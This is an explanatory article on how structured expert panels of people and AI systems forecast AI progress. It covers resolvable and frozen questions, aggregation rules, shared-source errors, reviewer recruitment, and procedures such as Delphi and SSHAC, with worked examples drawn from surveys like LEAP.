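# Averaging independent expert forecasts about AI when the experts share sources

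## What a structured expert panel is and why AI forecasters use one

A structured expert panel is a group of people, AI systems or both who answer the same questions with probabilities, under rules the organisers set in advance. The organisers then combine the answers by a formula. Risk analysts have used such panels to study nuclear plants, earthquakes and volcanoes, and researchers now use them to make forecasts about AI. The general name for the practice is structured judgment. In *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, Cooke and Goossens (2008) define its goal as treating expert opinions as scientific data.

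A small invented example shows all the parts of a structured expert panel. In December 2026, an organiser asks five reviewers (people or AI systems) in which year an AI system will first complete, without help, at least half of a fixed set of software projects that would each take a skilled engineer a year. Each reviewer works alone and divides 100% probability among five possible answers.

| Reviewer | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 or later, or never |
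|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| B | 20% | 35% | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| D | 5% | 10% | 15% | 15% | 55% |
| E | 25% | 35% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Average | 20% | 26% | 19% | 12% | 23% |

The organiser calculates the bottom row by adding up each column and dividing by five. For 2028, this gives (30 + 35 + 20 + 10 + 35) / 5 = 26%.

The organiser chose to fix the question, keep the reviewers apart, ask for distributions instead of single dates, and give every reviewer the same weight.

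Fixing the questions means settling their wording, the rules for deciding their outcomes and the cut-off date for information before anyone answers, which produces a frozen question set. Wording can change forecasts a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which sounds like much the same event.

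Collecting answers separately keeps the most talkative member from setting the result. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, noted that how much people talk in a group has little to do with how much they know. In experiments at RAND and elsewhere, groups that talked face to face were usually less accurate than the median of individual estimates.

Without a distribution, reviewer D's single best guess would have been "2031 or later", which hides the 30% probability that D puts on the next three years. Goossens and Cooke, in *Expert judgement*, say that single-number answers went out of fashion partly because they don't show uncertainty, which is large in the cases where organisers turn to experts.

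The equal-weight average is also called the "equally weighted linear opinion pool". In *Aggregating predictions from experts*, McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019) trace it to Francis Galton, who showed in 1907 that the plain average of a crowd's guesses was more accurate than the individual guesses. They also credit a 1961 paper by Stone, which extended the idea from single numbers to whole distributions. They report that more sophisticated weighting schemes have mostly brought marginal gains. Cooke and Goossens disagree, and prefer to weight experts by their performance on questions with known answers.

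### Distributions, quantiles and scores

A probability distribution over dates assigns a probability to every possible date, including "never", and these probabilities add up to 100%. A quantile is the date by which a given share of that probability has accumulated. In the average row above, 20% has accumulated by the end of 2027, 46% by the end of 2028 and 65% by the end of 2029. The 50% quantile, or median, therefore falls in 2029 (around mid-March, if that year's probability is spread evenly). The 95% quantile falls in the last box, but its date can't be determined because that box includes both 2031 and 2090. Cooke and Goossens avoid this problem by asking experts for quantiles directly, typically the 5%, 50% and 95% ones.

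Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will occur. The same test works for quantiles. Suppose an expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for 20 quantities that are later measured. If the expert is well calibrated, about one true value should fall below the 5% quantile, about one above the 95% quantile, and about nine between each of these and the median. If eight of the 20 fall outside the 5% to 95% range, the expert's ranges were too narrow.

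A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still unhelpful, for example by announcing a 30% chance of rain every morning in a town where it rains on 30% of days. Forecasters therefore also use scoring rules, which are formulas that compute a score from a stated probability and the outcome. The most common one for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If Reviewer A gives a 70% probability to the event happening by the end of 2028, A scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% always scores 0.25.

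The Brier score is "strictly proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they really believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and says so has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% would make it 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. But Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, warns that rewarding honesty is not the same as rewarding quality. An expert who gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 coin tosses scores 0.25 per toss whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although 100 heads would show that the expert was badly calibrated.

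In *rTaste* (2026), a test of research judgment in AI agents, the agents forecast the results of experiments they had designed. They scored 0.192 on average (lower is better), against 0.240 for a method that used only the rate at which such events occurred elsewhere in the test. An outside AI reader's score did not measurably differ from the agents', but averaging six AI judges' probabilities helped modestly, giving a score of 0.179.

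### Where the practice came from

The first of these exercises addressed a military question. In the early 1950s Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey of RAND asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. Dalkey and Helmer published their account a decade later in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). The method, which became known as Delphi, combined anonymous questionnaires, repeated rounds with controlled feedback, and a statistical summary of the last round.

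Dalkey tested the Delphi method in 1968 on university students, who gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac questions. The feedback rounds improved accuracy more often than not. It is doubtful how far this result applies to experts, since Cooke and Goossens cite evidence that skill on almanac questions does not predict skill in an expert's own field. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), also published by RAND, Sackman called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

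Structured expert panels took their engineering form in nuclear safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a catastrophic reactor failure down into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that they draw inspiration from this precedent. Many of the numbers the study needed were not in any record, and according to Goossens and Cooke, it was the first to use expert judgment extensively to fill such gaps. After critics questioned what rules governed the use of that judgment, the commission adopted a formal procedure for its next large reactor study, NUREG-1150. Hora and Iman (1989) list the procedure's principles in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, including choosing experts for diversity of opinion, training them against common biases and documenting everything.

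Earthquake analysts later adopted structured expert panels too. USGS's *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (2009) recounts that a committee on seismic hazard deliberated for four years before releasing guidelines on the use of multiple experts in 1997. The regulator has since updated them. Equal weighting was never automatic in this tradition. The committee wanted the result to represent the whole scientific community, and it argued that for this purpose an outlier on a panel of five might properly get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5.

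Meanwhile, Roger Cooke and colleagues at Delft University of Technology had built a track record for expert judgment. By 2008 their database held 45 panels, with 521 experts and more than 67,000 probability distributions, on subjects from volcanoes and dams to infected chickens and falls from ladders. Most of the panels also answered test questions whose true values became known afterwards, so the analysts could check the experts' accuracy.

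### Why AI questions invite a panel

Cooke and Goossens suggest consulting experts when there is relevant science but researchers cannot measure the answer directly. For example, a panel can estimate the toxicity of a chemical in humans when researchers have measurements on other species but cannot run the decisive experiment. Nobody convenes a panel on the speed of light, because physicists have measured it, or on the proclivities of a god, because there is no relevant science. Many AI questions resemble the toxicity case. Researchers can measure computing power, test scores and the length of the tasks that AI systems complete today, but they cannot yet measure what these will be in 2030.

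Forecasters use expert panels for AI because there is little data to model. McAndrew and colleagues point out that statistical models usually beat human intuition when data are plentiful and well structured, but no earlier technology is closely comparable to machines that match people across most kinds of work. Sarma and colleagues observe that even leading researchers have no track record in predicting such a technology, so although they know the systems well, nobody knows how well calibrated they are on this question.

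The trends also change speed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of software tasks that AI agents complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace towards the end, and that in December 2025 METR put one leading model at nearly five hours. Reaching a working year, about 2,000 hours, would take roughly a 400-fold increase, or between eight and nine doublings. AI systems would get there around the end of 2030 if each doubling took seven months, or in the autumn of 2028 if each took four. Reviewers A and D could agree about every past measurement and still disagree about the future doubling time, which the past data do not settle.

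Decisions about AI also have to be made before the outcomes are known. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act already calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate systemic risks by "state of the art" methods, without defining what those are. Jackson and colleagues write that nobody can show that a model of catastrophic risk is valid until there are outcomes to compare it with, and those outcomes are what the model is supposed to help people avoid. They are wary of the growing reliance on expert panels, which they see as partly a stopgap for tests of AI systems that measure too little, and they fear that it moves the burden of uncertainty onto subjective judgment.

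A panel can at least show what experts disagree about. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts differ about those effects mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

A structured expert panel has three main alternatives. Extrapolation models project measured trends, such as growth in computing power, but cannot predict a break in them. Prediction markets let people bet on outcomes and react quickly to news, but they work poorly for distant dates because bettors' money stays locked up until the question resolves. Large surveys collect the views of hundreds or thousands of researchers and show the spread of opinion, but small changes in the questions can shift the answers by decades. A panel is not really independent of these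 methods, since its reviewers have usually read the results of all three.

Dalkey called it nearly a tautology that the average of several estimates is never further from the truth than the individual estimates are on average. He also warned that a group has at least as much misinformation as any single member. Suppose five reviewers each name a date, and their errors are 18 months late, 12 early, 6 late, 18 early and 6 late. They miss by 12 months on average, but the average of their dates is exactly right because the errors cancel. Now suppose all five had also relied on one forecast that was 24 months late, and this moved each of their dates 24 months later. Their errors become 42, 12, 30, 6 and 30 months, all late. They now miss by 24 months on average, and the average of their dates is also 24 months late. Dalkey's claim still holds, but averaging no longer reduces the error.

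Reviewers can easily end up sharing a source in this way. Three AI models wrote most of the prose in Sarma and colleagues' own review, under human direction and checking, and the researchers write that they watched for blind spots the models might share. If one reviewer reads that review and another asks one of the same models, their answers will look independent even though they share a source. Averaging cancels only the errors that reviewers do not share. In the example, adding ninety-five more reviewers who trusted the same late forecast would leave the average about 24 months late.

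## Writing the questions and freezing them

A question is resolvable if two people who disagree about AI would still agree on the answer once the question's date has passed. "When will AI do a day's work?" fails this test. One reviewer may picture a chatbot that answers customers for eight hours, while another pictures an engineer's full working day, including meetings. If the first says 2025 and the second says 2035, they may not disagree, and their average of 2030 is not a forecast of either event.

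The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks a resolvable version of the question in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with top records in forecasting tournaments). In April and May 2026 it asked when an AI model would first succeed 80% of the time, on METR's test, at software tasks that take a human expert "8 hours or more". FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

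### The parts of a resolvable question

A resolvable question needs an event, a measure, a date, a resolver (whoever decides the outcome) and a fallback in case the measure disappears or changes. In the table below, the event comes from LEAP. The other rows are invented, modelled on LEAP's rules for other questions.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI model reaches an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours |
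| Measure | METR's time-horizon test, in the version in use on the day the organiser freezes the questions |
| Date | The year in which METR publishes the result: one box for each year from 2026 to 2040, one for "later" and one for "never" |
| Resolver | The organiser, using METR's published results |
| Fallback | If METR stops testing or changes the tasks, three outside specialists estimate what the original test would have shown |

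METR finds a model's time horizon by fitting a curve of the model's chance of success against task length. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. A model that manages eight-hour tasks 80% of the time should therefore manage 40-hour tasks about half the time. If horizons double every four to seven months, using the 80% horizon instead of the 50% horizon delays the event by 9 to 16 months.

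Small differences in the event's wording matter too. Read literally, success on tasks of "8 hours or more" includes 100-hour tasks, on which a model would do worse, whereas an 80% horizon of eight hours requires 80% success only on eight-hour tasks. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure a model some time after its release, or not at all. Unless the question specifies whether the release date or the publication date counts, a model released in December could count for either year.

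LEAP has detailed fallback rules for FrontierMath, a test of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, name the research organisation Epoch AI as the source of the scores. If someone alters the problems, FRI will commission a run on the April 2025 version. If nobody has reported a score in the final year, perhaps because models already solve more than 90% of the problems, FRI will settle the result with at least three experts from outside the panel. It may also adjust or disqualify a score if a model saw the problems in training.

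Precision makes the question narrower. The eight-hour question covers only software, and METR's researchers found that models did much worse on "messier", less structured tasks, which make up much of most working days. A model can also meet a criterion without doing what the organiser had in mind. LEAP asked when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting test that Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) introduced in *ForecastBench*. The median superforecaster said 2028, but *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), by the forecasting company Good Judgment, reports that many respondents who named an early date thought an AI win would mean little. The human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, while the benchmark's organisers test several AI systems every two weeks, so one might eventually beat it by luck. This argument is sound, although Good Judgment has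 an interest in it because the company sells superforecasters' work.

People can read even careful criteria differently. LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. Their median forecasts were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Some of the spread in the forecasts came from different readings of "substantially assist". Forecasters who gave high probabilities tended to count any meaningful speed-up of human work, while those who gave low ones required more.

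Many of the low forecasters also pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award. Under those rules, a proof published in September 2026 could not win before September 2028. But LEAP's question requires only a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the prize, that someone has found a solution.

### What freezing consists of

A frozen question set should fix the wording, the resolution rules, the information cut-off, any background material, the answer format and the aggregation rule (the formula for combining the answers). A dated public copy lets outsiders check that nothing changed.

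The aggregation rule belongs on the list because it can change the headline result. Reviewers A to E in the earlier table gave probabilities of 70%, 55%, 30%, 15% and 60% that the event would happen by the end of 2028. Their mean is 46% and their median is 55%, so an organiser who picks the rule after seeing the answers can choose whether to report "probably not" or "probably". Leaving out reviewer D would also change the result, by raising the mean to 54%.

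Organisers can do the same with whole questions. Despite extensive vetting, Murphy and colleagues had to exclude a question about AI in school classrooms from their analysis because forecasters had interpreted it in opposing ways. They had a good reason and disclosed it, but an organiser who is free to drop questions after reading the answers can also drop embarrassing ones. Organisers should therefore state the grounds for exclusion when they freeze the questions. A trial run with a few outsiders will also catch some confusing questions sooner.

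The answer format determines what the numbers mean. In its first wave, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which FRI at first reported as a 23% chance. A critic objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that a predicted vote share is not a probability. For example, someone who thinks a volcano has a 51% chance of erupting by 2050 might well predict that 100% of volcanologists will say in 2050 that it has erupted, while someone who puts the chance at 49% might predict 0%. FRI corrected its report within weeks.

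Without an information cut-off, reviewers answer the same question using different evidence. In late 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI's progress in 2025. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best reported score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 25%. According to figures in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 people on the leaderboard made their forecasts before the o3 announcement and 275 made theirs after it.

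The organisers also changed the reference scores in the survey several weeks after its release, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, some forecasters therefore started from a score of 55% and others from 72%. The updated FrontierMath score was still a poor guide, because it came from OpenAI's own tests, while the question resolved on Epoch AI's tests, which put o3 nearer 19%. A median over all the forecasters mixes answers to what were, in effect, different questions.

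Optional questions cause a milder version of the problem. In the 2025 survey, 380 people forecast scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems, but only 317 forecast AI companies' revenue, so the two medians come from slightly different groups.

### How much wording moves the answers

The best-known evidence comes from the surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes two ways of asking when machines will outperform people at everything. Some respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Although an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, the dates by which the combined forecasts gave each outcome a 50% chance were far apart in 2023,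 as mentioned earlier, and even further apart in the two previous surveys.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap may have causes besides the swap of "task" for "occupation". Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains it, and they list other differences between the two versions. Only the tasks version included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations version came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Answering these first may have reminded people of obstacles.

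The answer format also had a large effect. Half of the respondents received probabilities and gave years ("in how many years will the chance be 50%?"). The other half received years and gave probabilities ("what is the chance within 20 years?"). On the tasks question in 2023, forecasts from people who gave years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, while forecasts from people who gave probabilities reached it after 34.

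A 2023 FRI survey on human extinction by 2100, cited by LEAP's critic, found an even larger effect. The median answer was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they filled in "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. One of LEAP's researchers replied that this shows the difficulty of measuring very small probabilities more than the effect of phrasing. The researcher may be right, but an organiser who asks about rare catastrophes still has to choose a format.

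Alexander suggests in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the forecasts change so easily because many of the researchers in these surveys form an opinion on the spot. They work on things like computer vision or robot arms and may never have thought about full automation in those terms.

A question's wording pushes all the reviewers on a panel in the same direction, so adding reviewers does not average the effect away. A large panel can at least measure the effect by giving each of two wordings to a random half of its members. A panel of five is too small to split, but its organiser can give everyone both wordings and ask any reviewer whose answers differ by decades to explain why.

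### Frozen questions age

AI progress can make a question outdated within weeks. In November and December 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the test had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. The benchmark's publishers also replace the problems regularly, so later scores could be lower, but only the best score counts for this question.

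The eight-hour question became dated while people were still answering it. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the groups' median forecasts for the end of the year were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Reaching eight hours from there takes about 1.4 doublings. At four to seven months per doubling, that would happen between late October 2026 and late February 2027, well before the experts' median of 2030. Readers who see only the 2030 median need to know that most of the survey period came before this measurement.

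Other questions go out of date because somebody changes what they measure. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion from medium to high. The median forecaster gave this a 40% chance, but in April OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks, and the question never resolved. In July the maintainers of OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, changed most of its tasks. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* specified "the original 7 RE-Bench tasks", but the score that settled the question covered only five. With a fallback written in advance, everyone would have known what to do in each case.

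If an ageing question is rewritten, its answers are no longer comparable with earlier ones, so it is better to leave the old set unchanged, put its date on every result, and ask again in a new wave. LEAP plans to repeat its recurring questions once a year and uses one-off questions for unforeseen news. The organisers of the 2025 survey ran a new one for 2026, on benchmark scores, revenues, uplift (how much AI helps the people who use it) and public opinion. It closed on 25 January, and its aggregate forecast is the median of the forecasters' medians.

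Repeated waves are most informative when the same people answer. In summer 2025, respondents to LEAP's first wave forecast how AI's impact by 2040 would rate on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. FRI repeated the question nine months later and compared only the people who had answered both times, so new recruits could not explain any change. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Sarma and colleagues add that following individuals may help to separate real changes of mind from noise.

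The AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022 used the same wording, but only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also taken the 2016 survey. Alexander found that the predicted dates for 32 milestones moved later by a median of three years over those six years. This suggests that respondents were partly picking a number of years away that sounded reasonable, regardless of when they were asked.

Keeping the wording identical also meant asking about things that had already happened. An AI system had beaten top poker players in 2019, and three judges agreed that this met the survey's poker milestone, but the 2022 respondents expected the milestone to be met in 2027. The organiser should therefore resolve any question whose answer is already known before each wave. ForecastBench, by Karger, Bastani and colleagues, uses only questions that have no known answer when forecasters submit.

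### What freezing cannot do

Freezing the questions makes the answers comparable but not independent, and the background material in a frozen set can become a shared source. Forecasters in the 2025 survey were given a combined annual revenue of $4.7 billion for three leading AI companies. Part of that figure dated from August 2024, and the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Suppose three reviewers expect revenue to grow by factors of 2, 2.5 and 3. Their forecasts would average $11.75 billion if they started from $4.7 billion, but $16 billion if they started from $6.4 billion. The old figure makes each forecast, and therefore the average, 27% too low. Leaving out the background would avoid this error, but reviewers would then start from whatever numbers they found.

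Freezing the questions also cannot supply a question or answer option that was left out. The slowest of LEAP's three scenarios for 2030 included household robots that make coffee and load the dishwasher, and AI that can handle about half of all eight-hour freelance software jobs. The critic objected that the question had no option for a near standstill. The LEAP researcher replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Both points are fair, but readers cannot tell from the published result which panellists expect a standstill and which expect the household robots.

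The most important omission from a list of questions is often the link between what a test measures and what people want to know. About half of the 2025 survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, unlike real research with its millions of lines of code, so a high score does not show that AI can automate research. Forecasters can therefore expect the same scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will match people at all work, and they will appear to agree if every question is about benchmarks.

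## Choosing the reviewers and collecting their answers separately

After freezing the questions, the organiser has to decide who will review them and what the reviewers may learn from one another before answering. Most organisers say they want independent reviewers, which can mean reviewers who do not talk to each other before answering, who rely on different evidence, or whose errors are unrelated.

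### Separate answers, different evidence and unrelated errors

Organisers can stop reviewers from talking to each other by collecting their answers separately, but reviewers who have never met can still make the same mistake for the same reason.

This may have happened in LEAP. One of its early surveys asked experts, each answering alone, what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. But Murphy and colleagues note that everyone saw the same starting figure of 2%, which came from an early version of an economics paper. A later version put the share between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18%. If the experts reached that number by expecting a ninefold rise, they would have forecast 37% from the newer midpoint. If they pictured the workplaces of 2030 directly, the old figure had little effect on their forecasts. Although the experts answered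 separately, their forecasts rested partly on the same evidence, and any error caused by the 2% figure would have made them all too low.

Experts who use different evidence can still make the same error. An economist who studies company surveys and an engineer who studies test scores may have read none of the same documents, but both will underestimate progress if they assume that the next three years will look like the last three. Forecasters of many kinds have made this mistake about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, adds that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that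 year, and that it solved one in September.

### What each kind of reviewer adds

Subject experts can contribute private information, such as how a laboratory really works or why a test is easier than it looks, but they are hard to find. At a workshop that Jackson and colleagues ran for 22 specialists, participants considered domain experts the most valid source of estimates about AI risk, but said few people know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity well enough.

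Generalist forecasters are used to working with probabilities and base rates (how often similar things have happened before), and they may do as well as specialists on near-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that generalists would match experts on very technical questions, such as how much an AI model helps with a particular step of a cyberattack.

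Job titles are a poor guide to who will disagree. In LEAP's first three surveys, the differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers were small and rarely statistically significant. Karger and colleagues also found much more disagreement within their groups than between them. An organiser who recruits one economist, one engineer and one policy researcher may therefore get three people who think alike. Organisers learn more by asking candidates what data they work with and whose forecasts they follow.

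AI models are cheap and can answer hundreds of questions overnight. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses them as simulated experts alongside human ones, partly because suitable experts are scarce. Having a single model play several characters is not a substitute for a panel, though. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that two small experiments with multiple "personalities" found little or no improvement. It recommends combining three to seven varied runs from different families of models. Models from different companies can still make similar mistakes because they learn from much of the same public text.

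Human reviewers use AI models too. The same synthesis cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, made human forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. Allowing such help may therefore improve accuracy, but the organiser may get five human answers that rely on the same model.

### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, such as whether a company will file for a stock market listing by March. Metaculus compares them in a recurring contest called FutureEval. In spring 2026, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions that AI systems, or "bots", also answered. The bot team was made up of the ten bots that had done best on other questions. The scores below come from Wilson (2026), in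 *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the humans won.

| Season | Bot team's score per question against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, but four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

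The ForecastBench results are similar. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Good Judgment repeats its objection in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024. In FutureEval, though, humans and bots answer the same live questions, and the result is also close to a tie. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, in late August. He works with one of the competing companies.

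These results come mostly from specialised systems that search for news and combine several models. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. In a test about a year ago, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget, than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought they were still behind top superforecasters. Skill on questions that resolve within months is also limited evidence of skill at predicting AI in 2030, since both humans and AI systems have underestimated the pace of AI progress. AI models are good enough to include on the panel, but there is as much reason to doubt their answers about 2030 as a person's.

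### How two large studies recruited their participants

LEAP and the study of AI's economic effects by Karger and colleagues both recruited participants by category. The counts below are for LEAP's first three surveys and the economic study's final sample.

| Group | LEAP | Economic effects study |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | none |
| Economists | 68 | 69 |
| AI industry staff | 76 | 27 |
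| AI policy researchers | 119 | 25 |
| Superforecasters | 60 | 38 |
| General public | 1,400 | 401 |

LEAP's organisers found computer scientists through citation counts and highly rated conference papers, and economists through citations, conferences and an existing panel of leading economists. For industry, they looked for people who had contributed to frontier models or worked at well-funded AI companies. For policy, they approached research staff at institutions such as think tanks. They also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of influential figures in AI, and 172 people other invitees had recommended. Recommendations fill a panel quickly, but people tend to recommend colleagues who read the same things they do.

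Few people accept such invitations. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) finished the survey. They kept 121 after checking that each belonged to the intended group. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited.

LEAP's respondents also differed from its invitees. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk, made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents. The share from leading AI companies fell from 18% of invitees to 8% of respondents. The organisers gave over-represented groups less weight and the others more, and the results barely changed. This is reassuring, but reweighting assumes that the company staff who answered think like those who did not, and those who did not may have the most inside information.

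Participants in both studies answered online, with the same background material, and explained their forecasts in writing. LEAP pays experts $2,000 a year for monthly surveys and awards prizes for accuracy. The economic study paid experts $100 an hour for a survey that took about eight hours and awarded $500 prizes for the best explanations. An organiser who asks only about 2030 and 2050 would have to wait years to reward accuracy, so prizes for good reasoning are a sensible substitute.

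### Where each procedure allows contact

The simplest procedure is a single round of separate answers, as in the first section's example. Reviewers cannot copy each other, but nobody will correct a reviewer who has misread the question or missed recent news.

In a Delphi study, reviewers communicate only through the organiser. They first answer a questionnaire alone. The organiser then sends everyone a summary, typically the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, often with anonymous reasons. The reviewers revise their answers, again alone, and the cycle may repeat several times. Because the reviewers don't know who gave which answer, rank and charm have less influence. But they can all see the median and may easily drift towards it. In Dalkey and Helmer's original study, the seven experts' estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs at first and from 167 to 360 by the end, after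 some corrections by the organisers. Nobody has found out whether the narrower range was more accurate.

IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified Delphi with open discussion. Murray and colleagues use it to estimate how AI changes the risk of cyberattacks. For example, they might ask how likely a criminal group is to succeed in writing a certain kind of malware if the hardest coding task its AI model can solve is task X. They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Each expert first answers alone, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. The experts then discuss their answers as a group and may change them. The organisers combine only the answers given after the discussion.

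SSHAC is named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which produced the 1997 earthquake guidelines mentioned earlier. In the most elaborate version, the organisers assemble one database for everyone. At the first workshop, participants identify the most important issues and the available data. At the second, scientists who favour particular models defend them and take questions from the panel. Panel members then draft their own assessments, review them at a third workshop, and revise them. Outside reviewers follow the whole process. Panel members have to weigh every serious view, including those they reject in their own research.

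SSHAC deliberately gives everyone the same evidence. It aims to represent what well-informed scientists would think, so a difference that arises only because one member hasn't seen a dataset is a defect. The remaining differences should come from how members judge the same data.

### The dispute over shared evidence and discussion

A common evidence pack is a set of documents and figures that the organiser gives to every reviewer. It is useful because averaging cannot correct for a fact that most of the panel doesn't know. Suppose five reviewers estimate how long it will take AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours, and all of them expect horizons to double every five months. One knows that the current record is 3.1 hours and calculates about 7 months. The other four still believe it is 1.5 hours and calculate about 12 months. Their average is about 11 months. If the organiser had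 given them a pack containing the current record, all five would have calculated about 7 months.

AI reviewers need current information too. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a live test in which one AI system's Brier score became 3.6 times worse without its search tool.

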